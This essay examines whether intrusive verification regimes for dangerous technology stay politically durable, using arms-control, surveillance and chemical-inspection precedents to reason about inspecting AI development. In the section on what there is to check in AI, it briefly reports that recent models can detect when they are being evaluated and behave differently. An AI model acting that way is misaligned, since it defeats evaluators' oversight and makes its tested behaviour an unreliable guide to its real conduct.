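# The political durability of intrusive verification regimes for controlling dangerous technology

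## What verification regimes are and what it takes for one to last

On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a nuclear device beneath the Nevada desert with a team of Soviet scientists on site to measure it. A treaty the two governments had signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, largely because American officials doubted that they could judge the size of a Soviet test from abroad. In Nevada, scientists calculated the force of the explosion from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried close to the device. Four weeks later American scientists took the same kind of measurement at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The treaty came into force in 1990, and its protocol included a right to such measurements.

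The two visits were trials for a verification regime, meaning the rules, institutions and technical means by which one party checks that another keeps to a limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that must show its compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. In 1988 each government played both roles, an arrangement called reciprocity, in which every party accepts the inspection duties it imposes on others.

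In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear-policy analyst Panda (2026) separates checks inside states from checks between them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work inside states, looking for civilian nuclear material that has gone missing and could end up in a bomb. Arms control operates between governments, under whatever protocol they negotiate. Panda complains that people who borrow nuclear precedents for AI often conflate the two. The distinction matters here because a company that opens its books to a regulator has quite different reasons to stop than a government that opens its missile bases to a rival.

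Intrusiveness is how far a check enters premises, records or devices, and how much it reveals beyond what it is meant to establish. A check that enters further does not always reveal more. The Nevada cable went deep into a secret site, but a well-designed instrument of that kind produces little more than one number. A demand for a company's customer list can expose far more without anyone entering the premises.

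Political durability is a regime's ability to stay in force, in use and effective as governments, threats and technology change. A regime can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so the date a treaty lapsed is a poor measure of how long it worked.

### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Legitimacy is the belief, among those inspected and the wider public, that the inspecting body has a right to its powers. Political theorists also use the word for a standard that a body must meet regardless of what people believe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses it in this second sense, counting decisions as legitimate if the people they bind can follow the reasons for them and could reasonably accept those reasons. The belief and the standard are connected because people who cannot follow the reasons for a search will struggle to believe that inspectors have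 a right to conduct it.

A power can be legal without being legitimate. One of Rost's cases is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, with restrictions, although the court could not check the method because the vendor kept it as a trade secret. Rost still rates the program's legitimacy as "strained".

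A regime's effectiveness is separate from whether people accept its right to inspect. Spy satellites find missile silos whether or not anyone grants them that right, and a well-liked inspectorate may find nothing. A government can also comply without accepting the right to inspect, but compliance that rests on pressure lasts only as long as the pressure does. Iraq admitted United Nations weapons inspectors after its defeat in 1991, under sanctions and the threat of force. Its government never accepted their right to be there, and they were gone by the end of 1998.

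Rost rated six governance arrangements, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories, and found that legitimacy was under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct a system or to withstand shocks. Better institutional design seemed to help those capacities more than it helped legitimacy. With six cases and a single rater, this is a hypothesis, as Rost says. If it is right, good procedure alone may not be enough to secure consent.

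### The ladder of intrusiveness

| Step | What the checking party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite observation | Watches from outside, without asking | US and Soviet satellites counted missile silos under the SALT I accords of 1972 |
| Declarations | Receives the other side's own account | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and production plants |
| Record audits | Compares that account with the books behind it | IAEA inspectors go through a nuclear plant's ledgers of uranium and plutonium |
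| Remote sensors | Leaves instruments in place that keep recording | IAEA cameras watch spent-fuel ponds between visits |
| Routine visits | Enters agreed sites within an agreed quota | New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year |
| Challenge inspections | Demands entry at short notice because it suspects a violation | A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one anywhere on another member's territory |
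| Resident inspectors | Keeps staff at the site | Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant and Soviets beside one in Utah |

This order of intrusiveness is rough. Sensors can be much less intrusive than an audit if they are far enough away. The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network detects explosions from a great distance, and Panda contrasts this entirely remote system with the "extremely intrusive" INF Treaty. Procedures can also make a highly intrusive measure less so. Under managed access, inspectors and hosts agree on ways to answer the inspectors' question while the host shields unrelated secrets, for instance by draping equipment or letting inspectors pick a few rooms at random.

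The steps also support one another. A declaration gives a visiting inspector something to check, and a satellite picture can prompt a challenge inspection. Only the satellite works without the other side's cooperation. The higher steps all require the other side to submit declarations, keep cameras running or admit inspectors.

### Whose consent, and how regimes end

Governments have to agree to a verification regime before it can start, and they can end it most directly. They sign the treaty, pay the inspectorate and admit the inspectors, and most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after a few months' notice. A regime meant to last for decades will also have to satisfy governments that had no part in negotiating it. Panda concludes from nuclear history that domestic and international politics obstructed verification more than a lack of technical means did.

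Companies matter wherever the dangerous technology is on private premises, as most advanced AI is. They can sue, lobby for repeal or move the work abroad. They can also follow the letter of the rules while flooding inspectors with useless documents. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) identifies their main motive as fear that competitors will obtain the insights on which their advantage rests. States similarly fear that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

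Citizens seldom meet an inspector, but their data may be in the records an inspector reads. They tend to be alarmed by function creep, the use of a power or data for purposes beyond those a legislature approved. They can elect people who promise to abolish the power, or challenge it in court, but how much this matters depends on the country. A lawsuit that could stop an inspection programme in the United States has no close equivalent in China, so a regime that covers both has to survive two very different kinds of politics.

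When consent goes, the regime may end in any of four ways.

- **Formal exit.** A party withdraws. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.
- **Non-renewal.** The power runs out and nobody extends it. Some laws bring this about on purpose through a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. New START allowed a single extension, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026.
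- **Disuse.** The power stays on the books and nobody exercises it. On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed, so for almost six years the treaty was in force without them.
- **Dilution.** Inspections go on but detect little. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 IAEA cameras. Inspectors kept visiting its enrichment plants, but the agency lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making.

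Disuse is the hardest of these to interpret. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. It is unclear from the lack of requests alone whether the possibility of an inspection deterred cheating, which would mean the power was working, or whether governments had come to find it too provocative to use, which would mean it was no longer usable in practice.

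### What there is to check in AI

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers. Its developer sets those numbers by training, in which specialised chips run the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch. The chips are expensive physical objects, designed by a few firms and made by even fewer, so an inspector could in principle count them, track their sale and ask where they are. Thousands of them work together in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what the chips inside are computing.

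A training run is one long job on such a cluster, often lasting weeks. Its size is measured by its compute, the amount of processing it uses, counted in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a reporting duty or a limit applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The cluster then performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Somebody who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could therefore estimate fairly well whether the developer had crossed the threshold.

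Developers also keep internal records, such as logs of training runs, safety test results, incident reports and plans for the next model. Unlike a count of chips, these show what a model can do and what its makers knew, but they are also the records competitors would most like to read. Outside evaluators mostly get less access. According to Harack, developers usually let them question a model and see its answers, but not access its training data, algorithms or numerical weights. Those answers may be misleading because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

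Harack and colleagues conclude that verification should start with the chips. Of AI's three main inputs (compute, data and algorithms), compute is the easiest to control because it is physical. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort, using purpose-built hardware in the data centres and methods that test private data without disclosing it. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. These forecasts rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that better algorithms will get more out of each chip. The five-year estimate also depends on governments wanting to build the verification system. The central obstacle, in their view, is also political, because the openness that proves compliance may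 leave a state less secure.

### Why governments discuss this in 2026

Calls to slow AI development have made the question practical. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to "pace" work on the most advanced models. Panda observes that under any agreement to do so, each firm or country would need a way to know whether the others were honouring it.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to make the dialogue regular and to open a channel for AI incidents. Under the American terms, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the parties will "exchange views on risks and benefits",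 with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the White House's name for AI; Chinese statements keep the ordinary term.) The published terms contain no inspections, declarations or limits to verify. Even the duty to notify is vague, because neither government has explained which incidents would call for a warning, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

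Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November round of U.S.-China AI talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither topic. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the meeting or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

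The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). They can agree to talk while holding these positions, but an inspectorate would have to answer to somebody, and they are far apart on who that should be.

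### Three positions

One view is that intrusive inspection erodes the public consent it depends on. A frightened public grants the powers, but the fear fades, the powers spread to new purposes, and voters or courts take them away. A more hopeful view is that inspection can last for decades if it stays narrow and binds every party equally. A third view is that checks must be as strict as the danger is serious, because a mild regime that misses the one violation that matters has failed, even if it was popular.

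Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether people come to resent the intrusion itself or the sight of others escaping it, and how much inspectors learn that a rival could use. The case for narrow checks depends on whether they can catch serious cheating, while the case for strong ones depends on whether public fear of the technology outlasts the first few years without incident. Both become harder to defend as dangerous models need fewer chips, because inspectors then have to search smaller and more private places to find them.

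## The case that intrusive inspection loses public consent over time

The argument that people tolerate inspectors less over time is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the problem to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, who chaired a federal power company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants unanimously rejected most people's first idea, which was to outlaw atomic weapons, let each country build its own atomic industry and send inspectors to check.

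The case against inspection in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was partly technical. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel and making a bomb are the same, so inspectors would have to follow every stage and know as much as the operators. But the report gave more weight to human factors. It cited an estimate that one uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. These foreigners, with special legal privileges, would question people of any rank, keep track of where scientists worked and see some industrial secrets. The report predicted "serious social frictions", and expected Americans to find the prying as obnoxious as anyone else would. Good people would not want such dreary work, and the hostility would wear down those who took it. Diplomats and generals might tolerate another government's suspicion, but inspectors who acted on it among ordinary citizens would cause political trouble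 at home.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies and run the plants that could make bomb material, leaving countries only the safer activities. The idea of controlling the mines came from Oppenheimer, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the first bomb. Under the plan, inspection would be much simpler because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system, but they objected to relying on it alone.

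The Soviet Union rejected a version of the plan, and the world ended up with roughly the arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless. The IAEA has inspected national nuclear industries since the 1960s, with a few hundred inspectors worldwide. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, but friction has not destroyed it. However, the consultants were imagining great powers racing each other for the bomb, and most of the countries the IAEA inspects have promised not to build one. The consultants also expected trouble from the first day, so the claim that consent declines over decades needs further premises.

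### Why consent might drain away

1. **The burden falls on identifiable people, day after day.** Somebody has to fill in the forms, open the doors and answer the questions.
2. **The benefit is an event that does not happen.** Nobody can point to the attack or the accident that an inspection prevented.
3. **People remember errors and abuses.** Any large inspectorate will make some mistakes, and each becomes an argument for abolishing it.
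4. **The alarm that justified the power fades.** Voters who demanded action after a disaster turn to other worries.

If all four hold, opponents of a regime stay motivated and collect grievances while its supporters lose interest. The regime weakens politically even if it works perfectly, because success makes the danger look more remote.

### Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the US Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is an unusually well-documented example from surveillance law. It expanded the FBI's power to demand business records in intelligence cases, allowing the bureau to ask for "any tangible thing" and lowering the standard it had to meet (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The power came with a sunset clause, and Congress renewed it several times.

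Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk since late 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 a secret court approved the collection under section 215. Phone companies then had to hand over records every day showing the numbers, time and duration of nearly all calls, but not what anyone said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism. They could pull up every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and then go one step further. If each person had called 100 others, one such search could reach a million people.

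The public learned of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, then studied the programme for months with access to classified files. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), its chairman's testimony to Congress, reports that the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board concluded that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the collection. It recommended ending the programme, on the principle that such costs to privacy require "a strong showing of efficacy". Two of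 the five members dissented from that recommendation.

The board also saw no evidence of deliberate misuse, and the rule-breaking it knew of came mostly from the system's size and complexity. This complicates the premise about remembered abuses, because the programme lost legitimacy without a scandal over how the records were used. People learned instead that the government had been reading the law in a way no ordinary reader would have guessed. Medine argued that officials should have made their interpretation public when Congress renewed the power in 2006.

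The votes in Congress do not show a steady decline.

| Date | Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| May 2011 | Renewal for four years, unchanged | 250–153 | 72–23 |
| May–June 2015 | Renewal with an end to bulk collection | 338–88 | 67–32 |
| March 2020 | Renewal for three years, with modest reforms | 278–136 | No vote |
| May 2020 | The same renewal with more safeguards | No vote | 80–16 |

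Support in the House had fallen well before the disclosures. It recovered in 2015, when the USA FREEDOM Act left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request only those connected to a specific target. Some of the 88 members who voted no thought the reform was too weak, but most members were evidently willing to keep a narrower power.

The narrower version of the telephone programme did not do well either. In 2018 the NSA deleted about three years of records because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to hold, and by early 2019, before the law behind the programme expired, it had stopped using the system. The oversight board later found that this version had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

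By then, Congress had extended section 215 to 15 March 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The House passed a further extension without committee scrutiny or amendments, according to the digital-rights group EFF, but the Senate did not act in time. The Senate passed an amended bill in May, but House leaders dropped the vote after President Trump threatened a veto. His grievance was about a different power, which the FBI had used to wiretap a former adviser to his campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general had found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's wiretap applications. In this case the errors were remembered, and they stopped the renewal of section 215, which had nothing to do with them.

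The lapse surprised specialists. The law firm Wiley noted in *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) that Congress had typically extended these powers while it argued about reform. But renewal made little practical difference, because investigations already under way could continue under the old rules. EFF pointed out that the intelligence agencies had reported no disruption when the same provisions lapsed briefly in 2015. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed them as expired four years later.

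It is unclear how much of this came from a loss of consent and how much from the tool not working. A useful comparison is section 702 of the same surveillance law, which lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Snowden's documents exposed that programme in the same week, but the oversight board judged it valuable, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024 over loud objections. The two programmes differ in other ways, above all in whose communications they target, so this is only weak evidence that a power can survive exposure if its defenders have results to show.

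### Airport screening

American airports have screened all passengers and their hand luggage since 1973, and the federal government took over the job in November 2001, a few weeks after Congress passed the PATRIOT Act. Screening is a far more noticeable burden than section 215 of that act, because nobody could feel the NSA copying a phone record. More than two million people a day queue to have their bags X-rayed, and travelers have put up with federal screening for a quarter of a century. If a daily burden on identifiable people were enough to end a government power, airport screening should have ended before section 215 did.

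Airport screening has also survived despite poor evidence that it works. In tests whose results leaked in 2015, undercover agents got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The agency's acting head lost his job, but screening continued. It would have fared badly under the standard the oversight board applied to phone records.

One explanation for the durability of airport screening is that people are used to it and can see everyone else in the queue being searched too. Frequent travellers have been able to pay for a lighter check since 2011, but almost everyone on a commercial flight still goes through some screening. The search is also brief, reveals little and usually leaves no record. Another explanation is that a politician who abolished the checks would be blamed for the next hijacking, and nobody can prove in advance that there won't be one. The difficulty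 of seeing what an inspection power prevents can therefore help keep it in place, as well as weaken support for it.

The government has also dropped some of the most hated parts of airport screening, and the rest of the system has survived. The body scanners introduced widely in 2010 produced revealing images of passengers, so Congress required software that shows a generic outline, and the agency withdrew the machines whose manufacturer could not supply it. In response to a failed bombing in 2001, the government made travellers take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025.

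Airport screening is an overly favorable comparison for advocates of inspecting AI companies, because passengers carry no trade secrets, have no lobbyists, and can choose not to fly. Still, its persistence shows that intrusiveness alone does not determine how long an inspection power lasts.

### Whether the alarm fades

Polls on liberty and security support the last premise through 2013, but a 2015 poll contradicts it. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, the Pew Research Center found that 55% of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011 the figure was 40%. In 2010, Pew found that 47% worried more that anti-terrorism policies did too little to protect the country, while 32% worried more that they restricted civil liberties too much. In July 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's disclosures, 47% were more worried about civil liberties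 and 35% about protection. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 56% were more worried about protection and 28% about civil liberties.

Alarm about terrorism faded and came back with the next attack. Whether a power with a sunset clause survives therefore depends partly on timing, since it may come up for renewal when the public is calm or when it is afraid.

Alarm about AI is high now. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But the pollsters asked about pace, not about inspectors reading company records, and a poll of worried people cannot show what they will tolerate after ten uneventful years.

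### The argument applied to AI

Some critics of AI inspection complain that checks intrude too much, and others that they will not catch cheating. Narrower checks would answer the first complaint, but the second may call for wider ones, so a government that tries to satisfy one set of critics can easily provoke the other.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called global control of AI "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argued that useful and harmful research look so alike that monitors would have to watch everything a scientist did, and that researchers afraid of losing trade secrets or annoying officials would abandon valuable work. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophe. Thierer's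 argument is somewhat weaker against counting chips in data centres, which is much less intrusive.

Thierer found a more concrete target in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and create a federal department to monitor and control the technology. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it as authoritarian in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They argue that people ought to refuse such powers but give little reason to think that people will, and the polls suggest that many would currently welcome something of the kind.

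Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, is more worried about whether verification works. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and that anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Harack and colleagues, who would start with the chips, are more optimistic about what purpose-built hardware could verify.

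Koonin also makes a political argument, using climate policy as his example. The costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on identifiable groups, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing. Limits on AI would deprive doctors, farmers and software developers of tools they want, and he calls sustained restraint "probably unsustainable". But these people would be objecting to the limit itself rather than to inspection. They would have less reason to object if the limit covered only a handful of enormous training runs, at least until the tools they wanted depended on such runs. Koonin himself would have American laboratories keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to examine in confidence. He accepts a fair amount of intrusion at home, as long as people don't mistake it for worldwide control of AI.

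The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan connect the two complaints, arguing in effect that the checks become more intrusive because they are weak. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so no attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation will fully succeed. A government determined to stop the spread would need more and more power, first over openly released models, then over ordinary access to capable ones, and perhaps eventually over where researchers may travel.

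Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. They also give a counterexample, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance and the country accepted it.

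Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would rather put the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence and want it to become central. For cyberattacks, resilience means paying people to find software flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power grids fix theirs. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences help whether or not an attacker used AI, and they do not depend on knowing what every developer is doing.

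However, resilience faces some of the same political problems as inspection. Its benefits are also disasters that do not happen, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been slow to pay for it. Some resilience measures also require inspection. Someone has to check a laboratory's DNA orders and decide whether it should receive them, though this may be easier to accept than a search of an AI company because dangerous DNA sequences have few innocent uses.

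## The case that limited and mutual inspection can last

In July 1988, 24 American inspectors moved in beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each country then watched the other's factory gate around the clock, under a right that lasted thirteen years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected resident inspectors to cause constant friction between rival powers.

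People who have negotiated and run such inspections tend to think a regime can last if it is designed to answer a narrow question, put the same duties on every party, fix the number of visits in advance and settle the procedures before inspections begin. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) records that American negotiators required equality "both in limits and rights". Panda, drawing lessons for AI, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". The NSA's use of section 215 would not meet most of these conditions, because it covered nearly every telephone call under rules the public could not read.

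### Inspection under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, then sent inspectors on four kinds of visit. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the number of visits in the first six years.

| Type of visit | What inspectors checked | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
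|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The first lists of missiles and sites | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | The destruction of the missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | That a site had given up its banned missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | That banned missiles had not come back | 105 | 105 |

The Americans made more visits of the first three kinds because the Soviet Union had more to inspect. It destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the same duties placed a heavier burden on the Soviet side. Both sides made the same number of short-notice visits because the treaty gave each a quota of 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. By June 1994 each side had used its entire quota to date.

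For a short-notice visit, up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the site they wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to get them there. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the team had 24 hours to look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. The team could measure smaller ones only from the outside. The hosts took any photographs with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a print.

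At Votkinsk, inspectors had the even narrower task of checking that the Soviets were not shipping SS-20 missiles disguised as SS-25s. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, and the inspectors' procedure led up to measuring it.

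1. The factory told the inspectors about any shipment big and heavy enough to be a banned missile before it reached the gate.
2. The inspectors weighed and measured departing vehicles, and let through any that were too small or too light to hold one.
3. If the factory declared that a railcar held a large missile, the inspectors could X-ray the canister with a machine called CargoScan and measure the stage inside.
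4. Eight times a year they could pick a canister for the Soviets to open, and look in. The missile had to stay inside.

The inspectors could patrol the perimeter, but they had no right to enter the factory.

The United States had no missile that posed the same problem. It offered Magna for reciprocity, because the plant there had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, until 1987. Some 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and the Soviet inspectors at first checked the large ones with a tape measure and a fixed rod. After the second year, both countries would lose their resident teams if the Soviets went twelve months without assembling a look-alike missile. The Soviet team probably had little to find in Utah, but its presence meant that both countries had foreign inspectors at a plant gate. This mattered to Soviet officials at Votkinsk, who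 often raised the treatment of their colleagues at Magna. The American commanders flew to Utah to see for themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

People in Utah invited the Soviet inspectors to speak at service clubs and join in sports events. The Americans at Votkinsk were more confined. A nurse with the team recalled 30 people living on about two and a half acres, who had to ask a day ahead to leave and were often refused. Neither place saw much of the hostility that the consultants had predicted in 1946. However, the consultants had in mind hundreds of inspectors who would question staff and follow every stage of production. A team of 30 that stayed outside the fence and measured railcars avoided most of what the consultants objected to, so its success doesn't show that they were wrong about broader inspection.

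The two teams did quarrel, and their chiefs settled minor disputes at weekly meetings in Magna. Larger disputes went to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. In December 1989 the commission's diplomats signed an agreement that set out almost every step of the inspections at the gates.

The worst dispute came a few weeks later, over CargoScan. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, Soviet officials objected to how the machine stored its data, how the Americans would operate it and whether its X-rays were safe. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat in a building under American watch until 9 March, when Soviet officials moved it out and sent two more, also unscanned. The American commander declared a denial of treaty rights and asked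 the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

The treaty had also given the inspectors a cruder way to check whether the Soviets were cheating. While the argument about X-rays continued, they could see for themselves that at least one of the three missiles complied with the treaty, which probably helped.

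### Whether the stakes simply fell

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the American ambassador Steven Steiner put the total at 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties, not counting the resident teams' daily work. Comparison with the 1994 figures suggests that the Americans used nearly all of the 80 short-notice visits they had left, while Russia and the other successor states used fewer than half of theirs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Russia also chose not to use its right to keep a team at an American plant under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, although the Americans used theirs to stay on at Votkinsk.

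This pattern supports a sceptical reading, in which inspection lasted because it stopped mattering. The two sides had destroyed the last banned missiles by May 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. For the next ten years inspectors checked for weapons that neither side was in a hurry to rebuild. The inspection rights had expired by the time the stakes rose again, in the missile dispute that ended the treaty in 2019. In December 2018 Russia refused to let Americans inspect the disputed missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

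Inspection under the INF Treaty was most intense from 1988 to 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union still had enormous nuclear arsenals and the Votkinsk plant was assembling some of the most modern Soviet missiles. The regime also survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, because the United States persuaded Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to take over the Soviet duties. Inspections under New START continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Falling stakes probably explain why the INF inspectors had so few serious quarrels after 1990, and good procedures help to explain how they got through the earlier ones. Nobody knows whether those procedures would have survived the dispute over the new Russian missile, because the treaty set an end date for inspections, which passed before the dispute began.

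### Managed access

Inspectors could stay outside the fence at Votkinsk because they only needed to know the size of what came out. Chemical plants are harder to inspect because much the same equipment can make pesticides or nerve agents, so inspectors need to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles this through managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure for a challenge inspection.

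1. A member government sends a request, with the grounds for its suspicion, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors cannot come from either the accusing or the accused country. The accused government learns the location at least twelve hours before they land.
2. The accuser proposes a perimeter around the site. The host can propose a wider one, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach it. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and can check departing vehicles, except for personal cars.
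3. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their landing. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see, and the inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they think will work.
4. The host can remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present, and it can have inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all.
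5. For anything it keeps from the inspectors, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that nothing forbidden is going on. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

The last step keeps a host from using the others to hide things. The host can refuse to open a door, but it must then answer the inspectors' question another way.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes a fictional case that 28 experts from eight countries worked through. The United States suspects that Chamberlain, an invented country's state-owned farm chemical complex, is secretly producing chemical weapons. The OPCW sends 30 inspectors. The hosts propose a wider perimeter, keep the advance team at the airport until everyone has landed, and open the site exactly 108 hours after the first arrival. They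 have told all the workers except the manager to stay at home, and inspectors wait outside several buildings while someone looks for the keys.

In the research laboratory, the hosts let the inspectors enter five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area, but the hosts refuse to let the team in because it was not one of the five rooms chosen. They also refuse to allow samples from what appear to be drums of chemical waste. They offer samples of the waste-treatment plant's outflow instead, and these contain nothing suspicious. The inspection ends after 84 hours with questions unanswered, and the host government demands compensation.

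Random selection often misses forbidden work that takes up little space. If the work took up one of the 15 rooms, inspectors who picked five at random would find it one time in three. If it took up three rooms, they would have about a 74% chance of picking at least one of them.

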